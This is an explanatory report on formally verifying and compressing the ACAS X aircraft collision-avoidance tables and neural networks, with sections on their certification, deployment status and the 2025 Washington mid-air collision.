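| 83 knots | 660 knots | The networks advise a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft come within 309 feet. |
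| 68 knots | 652 knots | The intruder approaches from behind and would have missed, but the networks turn the ownship into its path. They come within 253 feet. |
| 571 knots | 710 knots | The aircraft are converging vertically. The networks advise right turns for the last 70 seconds, and the aircraft are 499 feet apart when they reach the same altitude. |
| 66 knots | 231 knots | After a long series of left turns, the networks switch to a strong right turn 17 seconds before the end of the encounter. |

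The second case is the most troubling because the networks cause the collision. Based on the published starting positions, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. A system can cause collisions like this and still have a low risk ratio, because the ratio compares the number of NMACs with and without the system.

Bak and Tran suspect that the problem in the fourth case comes from how the networks receive the intruder's direction. The switch happens as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, the full range of the input, even though the aircraft have barely moved. For the first case, they suggest training the networks to cover longer distances, or adding a "do not turn" advisory, since COC leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre.

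Three of the four intruders are flying faster than airliners normally do, so those collisions may have little practical importance. The fourth collision is harder to dismiss, because 66 and 231 knots are ordinary speeds for an unmanned aircraft and a turboprop. Random simulation would probably have missed it. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters at the same altitude with all speeds and directions equally likely, about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in an NMAC. In 150 million of these simulations, every intruder in an NMAC was flying at least 550 knots.

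### Where safety could be proved

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe in that range by checking 3.7 million pieces in 32 minutes. The proof failed at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the third collision in the table is a counterexample from that range. Few unmanned aircraft can reach 1,000 feet per second (592 knots), so the proof covers very little of the flying for which ACAS Xu is intended. The fourth collision shows that limiting the intruder to low speeds instead did not work.

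They also ran the networks at the two fixed speeds from HorizontalCAS and proved the rounded system safe. The proof took about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors. With rounded inputs, the same networks are safe at one pair of speeds and unsafe at others, so a proof at fixed speeds is little evidence of safety at other speeds. Researchers still often fix the speeds because this makes the problem much smaller. Christensen and colleagues did so in their 2026 study of HorizontalCAS.

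Bak and Tran tested networks trained from an early prototype, while the ACAS Xu standard uses tables, so the collisions are not evidence of a fault in certified equipment. They did not replay the encounters with the original table, so it is unclear whether compressing it into networks caused the collisions or the table would have led to them too. ACAS Xu equipment also gives vertical advice and applies further costs when choosing advice in flight, which might prevent some of these collisions or cause others.

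Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could be useful for certification. The network would then behave like a large table, which developers can check point by point, although its advice may be slightly worse. The equipment on the aircraft would also have to round the inputs.

### Proofs without a time limit

A verifier can also prove safety without following the flight, by using the "safeable" regions from the proofs about the ACAS Xa tables. It only has to check, for single decisions, that the network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists. The next decision then also starts from a state where a safeable advisory exists, so an aircraft that starts in such a state never reaches an NMAC, however long the flight lasts.

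Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, tried this on an early set of VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 units. Reluplex cannot handle the regions' curved boundaries, so they replaced the curves with straight lines that made the unsafe regions slightly larger. They then cut the regions into 42,032 slices, and Reluplex found bad advice in 3,957 of them, or about 9 per cent. Most often the network output COC when it should have issued an alert. After an earlier COC, the failures clustered about seven seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation. Some of the failures may come from enlarging the unsafe regions. The networks do not receive the closing speed, so the researchers had to assume that the intruder might stay alongside the ownship forever.

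Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed the approximation in 2024 and turned the idea into a general method. It starts from a controller that people have already proved safe and that allows several actions in each state. For a car following another, such a controller might always allow braking, but allow acceleration only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. The method extracts a condition from the proof:

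if the state is in the proven safe region, the action must be one that the proven controller allows

If the network meets this condition for every input, the original proof also applies to it, for unlimited time. The cell method can also give a proof for all time, but only if the set of reachable cells stops changing, and the method's overestimates often prevent that.

The condition usually contains squares, products and complicated combinations of "and" and "or", but ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions in a standard form. Teuber and colleagues' program therefore first replaces the curves with straight lines and divides the problem into pieces that an ordinary verifier can handle. For the aircraft networks, this took about 19,000 queries, whereas simply expanding the formula could have required up to 39 trillion. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the program checks it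 against the exact curves. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear around each counterexample, so the exact calculation involves only the network's few inputs, not its hundreds of units. The method therefore neither misses violations nor reports false ones.

Teuber and colleagues applied it to VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 units, for intruders in level flight and with 6 to 40 seconds left. They took the proven controller from Jeannin and colleagues' work on ACAS X. The results depend on the previous advisory:

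| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | – |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | – |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthened descent at 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthened climb at 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthened descent at 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthened climb at 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 |

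In one violation, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The network switches to a strengthened descent, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows six seconds later. Engineers could use the full list of violations to retrain the networks or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

The two positive results are weaker than they look. They exclude COC, the most common kind of bad advice in the 2019 check. The previous advisory also changes during a flight, so an aircraft can switch from a network that meets the condition to one that does not. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found violations even after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend".

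These results are compatible with the 2019 proof that VerticalCAS is safe, which covered different networks, each with five layers of 25 units. That proof also considered only encounters that began at the edge of the system's range, with accelerations close to their expected values. Teuber and colleagues checked every state in the proven safe region, including some that an aircraft following the networks' advice might never reach. Meeting their 2024 condition would therefore also protect an aircraft that an unexpected manoeuvre had put in an unusual state, a case the 2019 proof does not cover.

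Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) later extended the method from aircraft to cars in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They proved that a modeled car in a single highway lane never hits the car ahead or behind, however long the trip lasts and even if reaction times and braking force vary. When they compared this model with the simulator used to train a neural network driver, they found that the simulator did not match the written specification of the problem. They tried to correct the mismatches but still found numerous counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment.

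## Can the table be shrunk without changing its advice?

The table can be shrunk without changing its advice if the smaller version only has to give the best advisory at each grid point. One method, a safety net, keeps the neural network and stores a correction for every state where the network disagrees with the table. The other, a binary decision diagram (BDD), replaces the network and encodes the table's advice exactly. But the BDDs and the latest safety nets leave out the advisories' costs, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders or when its sensors are uncertain.

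### Correcting the network's mistakes

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed safety nets for the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu. Before flight, a program finds the states where the network's advice differs from the table's and copies the correct entries into a small extra table. In flight, the equipment looks in the extra table first and runs the network only if the state is not there. The combination gives the full table's advice however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network makes the extra table larger.

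To find the disagreements, Damour and colleagues divided the space between grid points into boxes with a grid point at each corner. For each box, they used verifiers to find every advisory the network could give inside it, then checked that the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the corners. They used DeepPoly, a fast but approximate verifier, for the easier boxes and the slower exact solvers Reluplex and Planet for the rest. Any box that failed this check went into the safety net. The checks take a lot of computing, so they covered only τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft, which left 304,000 boxes.

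According to Christensen and colleagues, the two best designs in that study agreed with the table about 95 to 96 per cent of the time, and their safety nets took up 162 kB and 39 kB. They give the networks' sizes as 122 and 218 MB, but the "MB" may be an error, since a network with six layers of 50 neurons takes up only 53 kB.

In June 2026 Christensen and colleagues released the first public safety nets, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They trained each network five times, kept the best version, and compared it with the table at every grid point:

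| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks learned only which advisory is best, not the score of each one. For small VerticalCAS networks, this reduced the share of states that needed correcting by a factor of at least ten.

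These totals are about an eighth of the size of the HorizontalCAS table, which is about 41 MB, and about a fifth of the size of the VerticalCAS table, which is 1.22 GB. Christensen and colleagues report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS because they compare the totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS Xu table needs.

Even those figures are too favorable to the safety nets, because the original tables also store costs. A plain table with one byte per grid point for the best advisory would take about 2 MB for HorizontalCAS and 36 MB for VerticalCAS, each less than the corresponding safety net. The VerticalCAS safety net is larger mainly because each correction takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce its total to about 20 MiB. The plain table could also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is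 enough to distinguish nine advisories.

They also warn that a safety net for real equipment would be considerably larger. They estimate that the full ACAS Xu has 1.2 billion states per network. If 0.35 per cent of those needed correcting, as in HorizontalCAS, 40 networks would require about 170 million corrections. At 13 bytes each, the size of a compact HorizontalCAS entry, the corrections would take up over 2 GB. The error rate on a more detailed table could be higher or lower, but low error rates on a small system are weak evidence that the method would fit on an aircraft.

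### Grid points and boxes

Checking a network at every grid point verifies all the advice it will give in use only if the equipment never runs it on states between those points. Christensen and colleagues ensure this by first rounding each state to the nearest grid point, much as Bak and Tran suggested for certification.

Rounding to the nearest grid point introduces an error in the intruder's position. At the edge of the HorizontalCAS grid, where neighbouring points are 8,000 feet apart in range and 9 degrees apart in direction, this error can reach 4,000 feet in range and about 4,400 feet sideways. The ACAS Xu prototype also used the nearest grid point, so rounding does not change how its table works. But the vertical logic interpolates costs between grid points, so a rounded version can match its table at every grid point and still give different advice elsewhere.

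The box method needs no rounding. If a box passes, then at every point inside it the network gives an advisory that the table gives at one of the box's corners. This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but it is looser than exact agreement. If the table gives COC at one corner and "weak left" at another, the network may give either anywhere in the box. Damour and colleagues proved more about each region they covered, but they covered only one value of τ and one pair of speeds.

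### Encoding the table exactly

A BDD is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged. Suppose the advice is to turn if the intruder is close and is also either ahead or converging, and is otherwise COC. A table needs eight rows, one for each combination of answers, but a BDD needs only three questions:

1. Is the intruder close? If not, the advice is COC.
2. Is it ahead? If so, the advice is to turn.
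3. Is it converging? If so, the advice is to turn, and if not, it is COC.

The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. A diagram that starts with "ahead" followed by "close" needs two copies of the "close" question, because different things follow from each, so it has four questions in total.

In April 2026 Boniol and colleagues applied this to the five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has almost 90 million states. They numbered the grid values of the six remaining variables and wrote the numbers in binary, using 30 bits per state. Each question in the diagram therefore concerns a single bit. For each advisory, they built a diagram of the states in which the table gives that advisory.

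Boniol and colleagues used Gray code, a numbering in which neighbouring values differ by only one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100 in ordinary binary, which flips all three bits, but changes 010 to 110 in Gray code. Neighbouring states usually have the same advice, so fewer flipped bits mean more identical branches to merge. Software then searched for a better order in which to test the bits, which cut the diagram used after a strong right turn advisory from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The new order put the bits for τ last. Boniol and colleagues take this as a sign that τ affects the advice less than the other variables do, and that it may have been a poor choice for dividing the table among 45 networks.

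Finally, they confirmed that exactly one advisory applies in every state. This let them drop the largest of the five diagrams, since its advisory must apply whenever the other four do not. They turned the result into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked it against every table entry.

The code for each table takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, while the table itself takes up 944 MB. The code for all five tables takes up about 12 MB, a tenth of the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues estimated would fit on existing equipment. Part of the saving comes from discarding the costs. Storing only the best advisory, at one byte per state, would take up 90 MB per table. Merging branches shrinks that by a further factor of 30 to 50, with no errors at any grid point.

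The diagrams are also fast. Boniol and colleagues timed 10 million random states on a desktop computer and several small boards. These are some of the results, in microseconds:

| | Network, average | Network, slowest | BDD, average | BDD, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 3,010 | 0.45 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 16,358 | 7.4 | 5,786 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 4,574 | 5.4 | 404 |
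| Kria KR260 | 199 | 1,400 | 3.1 | 188 |

The full table was too large for the small boards. On the desktop, it took 123 microseconds on average and 7,964 at worst. The BDD had the shortest worst-case time on every machine, and on a programmable chip it never took more than 2.2 microseconds. These worst cases are the slowest times observed, not proven limits. Some of the network timings look doubtful. The fastest on the desktop is 9 nanoseconds, too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications a network requires.

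### Why the costs matter

A BDD gives the best advisory but not how much worse the others are. With two intruders, this can leave the equipment unable to choose. Suppose these are the costs for each intruder:

| | COC | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intruder | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Second intruder | 12 | 15 | 1 |

The best advisory is a left turn for the first intruder and a right turn for the second. The equipment can choose between them only if it has the costs, which show that a right turn is nearly as good for the first intruder, while a left turn would be bad for the second.

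Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their diagrams correctly handle a single intruder. That is true only if the state is known exactly and the equipment adds no further costs in flight, because the diagrams contain no costs to average or adjust. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues have the same limitation.

Storing the lowest cost in each diagram would take about 15 more bits and make the diagram much larger. To make room, Boniol and colleagues suggest separately handling large regions of constant advice, such as those where the advice is always COC. Nobody has yet shown that an exact version with costs would still be small enough.

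### Why the public networks match so poorly

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 public networks with the corresponding tables to show why an exact method is needed. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's advisory was COC, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was a turn.

These figures probably exaggerate the errors that compression causes, because the networks almost certainly came from a different table. The networks appeared in 2017, and Bak and Tran's title calls their source an "early prototype". Boniol and colleagues cite the European ACAS Xu standard of December 2020 for their tables. The grids also differ. The training table that Julian and colleagues describe had 120 million states in total, or about 24 million for each previous advisory, against almost 90 million in the later tables. The networks cover nine values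 of τ, and the later tables cover ten. A disagreement could therefore mean that the network is wrong, or that engineers changed the advice after the network was trained.

Boniol and colleagues do not report comparing the same networks with their own training table, which would separate the two causes. The closest figure comes from the single large network of 2016, which matched its own table in 90 to 94 per cent of the states where the advice was to turn. The 2026 comparison may also have tested each network at values of τ other than the one it was trained for, which would lower the agreement too. The result is a good reason not to use the public networks in place of the standardised tables, but it does not measure how accurately a network can compress a table.

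### The ten properties on the tables

BDDs also make properties easy to check. Boniol and colleagues built one diagram of the states that a property covers and another of the states where the table's advice would break it. If the two have no state in common, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, each shared state is a counterexample.

They tested the ten properties from *Reluplex* this way and found that four of them fail on at least one table. They conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables. Whether that is right depends on which networks each property was originally about:

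| Property | Networks it was about | Result on those networks | Tables where it fails, by previous advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the cost of COC stays below a limit | All 45 | Holds | COC, strong left, strong right |
| 2. For the same intruder, COC does not have the highest cost | The 36 with a turn as previous advisory | Violated on nearly all | COC, strong left, strong right |
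| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | COC, τ = 0 | Holds | Weak right, strong right |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | COC, τ = 100 | Violated | Weak left, weak right |

*Reluplex* proved property 5 for one network, whose previous advisory was COC, and the property also holds on the COC table. It fails only on tables whose networks nobody had claimed it for, so those failures don't contradict the proof. Properties 2 and 7 were violated on the networks, so their failure on some tables doesn't contradict a proof either. Property 7 holds on the COC table despite failing on the network, and property 8 likewise fails on its network but holds on the matching table.

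Boniol and colleagues point out that *Reluplex* never clearly explained why it tested most properties on only some networks. This is fair, since the description of property 5 does not mention a previous advisory. But the property's formal definition does name the network, and later researchers have read the properties the same way. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), for example, requires each network to satisfy only the properties that apply to it.

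Property 1, the only one originally claimed for all 45 networks, requires the cost of COC to be at most 1,500, but the diagrams contain no costs. Checking property 2 requires knowing which advisory has the highest cost, and the diagrams record only which has the lowest. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they translated either property.

The two properties cover the same states, and their results are identical on all five tables. One possible explanation is that both became the simpler statement "the advice is COC". If so, a failure means only that the table advises a turn for some distant intruder, which Property 1 allows if the cost of COC stays below the limit. Boniol and colleagues checked their counterexamples against the original tables, which contain costs, and report that all are real violations, but they do not say which statement was violated. Also, a limit of 1,500 is equivalent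 in both versions of the table only if their costs are on the same scale. The evidence therefore does not show that any property proved for a network is false for the corresponding table.

The results for the properties that passed should also be read with some caution. Property 4 covers only intruders flying at 700 to 800 feet per second and 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, while each table has just 12 intruder speeds and 41 distances. Very few grid points can lie in that range, and if none do, the property holds trivially. Boniol and colleagues do not report how many states each property covers. Rounding could also move a real encounter from inside the range to a grid point outside it, which the check did not include.

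They added an eleventh property of their own, which holds on all five tables: if the intruder is behind the ownship, flying in almost the same direction and no faster, the advice is COC. They present it as an example of what BDDs can check and network verifiers usually cannot, because it compares two inputs. But *Reluplex* could express this property too, since it defines properties as sets of linear conditions and "no faster than the ownship" is linear. The clearer advantage of the BDD is that the result applies to the table itself rather than to an approximation of it.

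### Is the table or the property the specification?

When a property and a table disagree, either could be wrong. Damour et al. and Christensen et al. treat the table as the specification, so a smaller version is correct if it gives the same advice. The table defines the right answer at every grid point, and a computer can check them all. If the advice is identical in flight, the simulations and flight tests of the table also remain valid for its replacement. Christensen et al. argue that checking every grid point meets several European objectives for certifying machine learning.

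However, comparing a compressed table with the original cannot reveal mistakes in the original. An exact copy of the early ACAS Xa table would have kept the "do not climb" advice that turned a safe crossing into a near mid-air collision. Treating the table as correct also means counting improvements as errors. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, a network avoided a near mid-air collision by alerting seven seconds earlier than the table did, but a safety net would have overridden that alert.

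The alternative is to treat the properties as the specification. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* does this by adding a component that changes a network's output whenever that output would violate a property. The method guarantees that all 45 networks satisfy the properties that apply to them. But the ten properties don't cover most encounters, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice. Some of the properties also don't match what designers want. *Reluplex* judged violations of property 2 acceptable, so forcing a network to satisfy it would change the network's output for no benefit.

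Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the properties should be the ground truth. The table seems the right standard for compression, which aims to preserve advice that has already been tested. The properties seem more useful for testing the table, provided that an engineer examines each conflict instead of assuming that one side is right. For example, the violations of property 5 involve an intruder already within 500 feet, so the property may be badly chosen. A strong turn despite large vertical separation, which violates property 7, looks more like a needless alert that engineers might want to remove. The ACAS Xa developers also reviewed the counterexamples from Jeannin and colleagues case by case.

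BDDs make this kind of testing much easier, but the ten properties still only cover single decisions. Irfan and colleagues could not always prove the small-drone table safe over a whole flight, and an exact copy of it would have the same problem.

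## What have regulators approved?

Regulators in the United States and Europe accept ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II, but in June 2026 no airliner was flying with it. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, has had a published standard since 2020 and a route to US approval since February 2026. The standards for both systems specify lookup tables. A manufacturer replacing the tables with a neural network would face further rules on machine learning.

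### From prototype to standard

In the United States, after RTCA publishes a performance standard for new avionics, the FAA issues a technical standard order (TSO) that adopts it as the minimum for that type of equipment. A manufacturer can then apply for approval of a particular product, and installing it in an aircraft needs a separate approval. A TSO therefore doesn't mean that an approved product exists.

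| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2013 | Flight test of an ACAS Xa prototype |
| October 2018 | RTCA publishes DO-385, the standard for ACAS Xa and Xo |
| February 2020 | The FAA's TSO-C219 for ACAS Xa and Xo takes effect |
| December 2020 | RTCA and EUROCAE publish DO-386 and ED-275 for ACAS Xu |
| March 2022 | The FAA stops accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment, and ICAO's council adopts provisions for ACAS X |
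| June 2023 | RTCA and EUROCAE revise the ACAS Xa standard |
| March 2025 | The European Union admits aircraft with ACAS Xa |
| February 2026 | The FAA issues TSO-C211a, which covers ACAS Xu |

Flight tests had a supporting role, because a test campaign can stage far too few encounters to measure how often rare collisions occur. They are more useful for checking sensors and tracking on real aircraft. Airport Technology describes tests at Mojave, California, where the FAA, Northrop Grumman and the avionics company ACSS tried out a sense-and-avoid system for unmanned aircraft. Such tests continue, and according to Flying Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X* (2026), Reliable Robotics has flown a remotely piloted Cessna Caravan around a California airport to collect data for standards on large unmanned aircraft.

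The US approval for ACAS Xu came more than five years after the standard, DO-386. A March status list from the FAA (2026) gives TSO-C211a, a general order for "detect and avoid" systems, as the agency's response to DO-386. It also gives January 2027 as the expected date for new guidance on installing ACAS Xa.

Europe took about as long to approve ACAS Xa. Its rules required version 7.1 of the TCAS II logic, so an airliner with ACAS Xa instead could not legally enter European airspace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started work on a change in December 2019, consulted the public in May 2023, and recommended the change in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then changed a few words of the rule, so that turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh over 5,700 kg or can carry more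 than 19 passengers must now have either version 7.1 or ACAS Xa.

The European change does not require anyone to switch to ACAS X. It also does not approve ACAS Xu, because the equipment requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft. EASA left out ACAS Xo because nobody had yet assessed its use in European airspace.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The ACAS Xa standard, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* (2018), has 1,366 pages in two volumes. The first sets performance requirements and describes bench tests, including tests of the collision avoidance logic. The second contains the algorithms, written in the programming language Julia, with a commentary. The standard includes the tables these algorithms read, so every manufacturer starts from the same numbers.

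The ACAS Xu standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), has the same structure. Its 764-page algorithm volume does not cover how the tables were optimised and refers readers to another document for that. The volume justifies only some of the design decisions. If the commentary and the algorithm conflict, the algorithm is correct by definition.

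A manufacturer therefore has to show that its product implements the standard, not that the advice is good, and it doesn't need the encounter model, the costs or the optimiser. RTCA, EUROCAE and the regulators used simulation to settle whether the advice was good before they accepted the standard. A product that faithfully copies a bad table entry still complies, and an engineer at the company can't tell from the standard whether an odd entry is an error or a deliberate trade-off.

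Corrections have to go through the committees. The 2023 revision of the ACAS Xa standard, announced in EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023), included changes that people proposed while building early implementations and developing the other variants.

How thoroughly a manufacturer must check its software depends on how dangerous a failure would be. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation by an FAA engineer, describes how the agency's view of that danger changed. Approvals for TCAS II listed only one kind of failure, loss of the alerting function. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided head-on over Brazil after the jet's crew failed to notice that their transponder and TCAS were not working. The FAA later expanded its list, and for ACAS Xa it classes a missing or incorrect RA as "hazardous" and a false one as "major".

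The software must therefore meet Level B of DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, whose levels run from A for the most dangerous failures to E for those with no effect on safety. The FAA accepts a somewhat higher probability of failure than is usual for Level B, because air traffic controllers, or pilots looking out of the window, may still prevent the collision.

A lookup table fits DO-178C's category of "parameter data item", a file that changes what a program does without changing its code. Developers have to show that the file has the right structure and that every value in it is correct. For an ACAS X table, the ACAS X standard supplies the correct values, so developers mostly have to confirm that the file on the aircraft is identical to the published one.

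Treating the table as data also limits what the other tests can establish. At Level B, tests must execute every statement in the code and take every branch in both directions. TCAS II has many branches, so this requires a wide range of encounters. A routine that looks up a table has few branches, and a handful of encounters could exercise all of them while reading almost none of the table's millions of entries. Full coverage of the code is therefore no evidence about the advice, and confidence in the advice depends on the earlier simulations.

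Manufacturers may use a different method from the one in the ACAS Xa standard if they provide evidence that the whole system performs equally well. But they must follow all the interoperability provisions, because aircraft from different manufacturers have to coordinate their advice. The allowance for different methods seems to be the natural route for a compressed table, but it is unclear how much evidence would be needed, because the FAA has yet to certify even the ordinary version.

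### Is anyone flying with it?

There is strong evidence that ACAS Xa was not in service up to June 2026. In September 2023, Maggard reported that the FAA had certified no equipment under TSO-C219 and had received no applications. In its January 2026 final report on the Washington collision, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that nobody had deployed an operational ACAS Xa system. A few weeks later, The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version for airplanes. In June, AIN described ACAS Xa as approved in Europe but not yet deployed, in *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026).

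Bianco's article *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, written in May 2026, claims instead that the system had been operating on commercial aircraft for years. Bianco is a former FAA air traffic manager, and the approvals he lists are real. But they only permit airlines to use ACAS Xa, and he names no airline, aircraft type or product that uses it. He also writes that the versions on board compress the table with neural networks, which is true of the research prototypes but not of the standard. The NTSB could examine the accident aircraft's equipment and question the FAA's experts, so its account is much more reliable.

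The delay was partly because Boeing and Airbus would not fit a system that their customers could not use in Europe. Airlines have been able to use it there since March 2025, but they still have little reason to switch. US rules accept either system, and although the FAA no longer certifies new TCAS II designs, manufacturers can keep producing the existing ones indefinitely. According to the NTSB, they would have to move to ACAS Xa only if TCAS parts ran out.

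Cam Morast, a product manager at ACSS, told AIN that current rules will require ACAS Xa only on aircraft with an entirely new type certificate, not on updated versions of existing airliners. He therefore expects the system to appear between 2035 and 2040, some 20 years after the standard. ACSS appears to be the only major avionics company working on this equipment, although its competitors may simply not have answered AIN's questions.

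Operators of unmanned aircraft may adopt ACAS X first. They have a stronger reason to buy it than operators of crewed aircraft, because no pilot on board can look out for traffic. ACSS plans to certify an ACAS Xu product in 2027 and a product for helicopters around 2029. Reliable Robotics intends to pair ACAS Xu with a radar on its aircraft, so that they can also avoid gliders, balloons and other traffic without transponders.

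### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet had TCAS II, which could detect the helicopter because its transponder was working. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system.

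About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic". They were 448 feet above the ground, and the helicopter was about one nautical mile away. The system issues no RAs below 900 feet during a descent, so the crew received no instruction to climb. It also silences the spoken traffic advisory below 400 feet, so an alert a few seconds later would only have appeared on a display.

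Wagner told the board that TCAS had worked as designed. The FAA defines a missing RA as one that is late or absent when a threat is present, and by the ordinary meaning of those words, an RA was missing here. But because the equipment had followed its specification, testing it against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

The altitude limit was introduced because early equipment could not distinguish aircraft in flight from those waiting beside the runway, so arriving aircraft received RAs against traffic on the ground. Modern transponders report whether the aircraft is airborne, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limits after this change.

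ACAS Xa has the same limits as TCAS II. According to The Air Current, its designers kept them so that crews trained on one system could use the other. These limits are among the hand-written penalties outside the table, so the optimisation did not balance the benefit of an RA at 500 feet against the nuisance.

Investigators and the FAA simulated the accident with different equipment:

| Equipment in the simulation | Result |
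|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with the present limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but no RA |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of an NMAC falls by more than 90 per cent |
| Prototype ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with no change to the jet | Traffic advisory to the helicopter crew 73 seconds before the collision; risk of an NMAC falls by more than 50 per cent |

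The first row matters most for the argument about replacing TCAS II. Installing the approved version of ACAS Xa alone would have given the crew more time to look for the helicopter, but no instruction to avoid it. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, said the same at the NTSB's hearing, FlightGlobal reported.

The 90 per cent figure is persuasive about this collision. The jet was still at 341 feet six seconds before impact, so a limit of 300 feet would have allowed an RA for almost all of the final approach. The figure is weaker evidence about low-altitude flying in general, because it comes from the circumstances of one accident and excludes the extra alerts that other aircraft would receive.

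Pilots' behaviour could also reduce the benefit. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, 65 per cent of pilots comply with RAs to climb and 70 per cent with RAs to descend, and fewer do so near the ground. If the simulated crew always complied, a real compliance rate of 65 per cent would bring the reduction down to roughly 60 per cent. Crews might comply more often if ACAS Xa gives them fewer needless alerts, but nobody can measure that until airlines use it.

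To lower the limit, engineers would need to delete a penalty and also have a separate rule against descending into the ground, as TCAS II does. The table ignores height above the ground, so it rates a descent at 500 feet the same as one at 30,000. ACAS Xr has a mode that instead treats the ground as another intruder to avoid. Experts at the hearing also questioned whether an airliner about to land could always climb quickly enough to follow an RA.

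Rorie and Sadler found that all the pilots in their study favoured lower limits, provided that needless alerts near the ground did not increase significantly. The pilots judged storyboards in an online meeting and did not fly the scenarios, so the study does not show how they would react to an RA at 500 feet.

### The recommendations and the response

In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations, of which these concern ACAS X:

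- Require ACAS X on newly built aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and retrofit it to existing ones.
- Study whether ACAS Xa could issue alerts at lower altitudes, and if this is safe, require the change on all those aircraft.
- Require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports, once its standard is published.
- Make the spoken traffic advisory give the other aircraft's direction, distance, relative height and vertical movement.
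- Show on the display which way the other aircraft is heading.

The FAA replied in May. According to The Air Current, it agreed to update the standards for collision avoidance systems and said this might include new altitude limits. It did not commit to requiring ACAS X on any aircraft until the industry committees have dealt with those standards. It promised a further update on all the recommendations by the end of May 2027.

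Congress could force a faster pace, but the House and Senate passed different bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act focuses on ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. For ACAS X, it only requires the FAA to draw up a plan. The bill passed the Senate in December 2025 and failed in the House by one vote in February 2026. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in March. In June, AIN reported that negotiators were trying to reconcile the two.

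The ALERT Act goes further on ACAS X. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), it requires the FAA to study lower altitude limits. A committee then has a year to recommend how to introduce ACAS Xa, after which the FAA has 18 months to propose a rule and another 18 months to finalise it. If each step took the full time allowed, the final rule would come four years after the committee first met, and airlines would have until a later deadline to install the equipment.

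In its analysis of an early version of the bill, the NTSB objected that the bill required only a study of the "feasibility" of lower limits, although the NTSB's own recommendation uses the same word. Its better objection was that the bill required the committee to consider a favourable result but did not require anyone to act on it. NTSB staff also worried that the bill's many conditions could slow down ACAS Xa.

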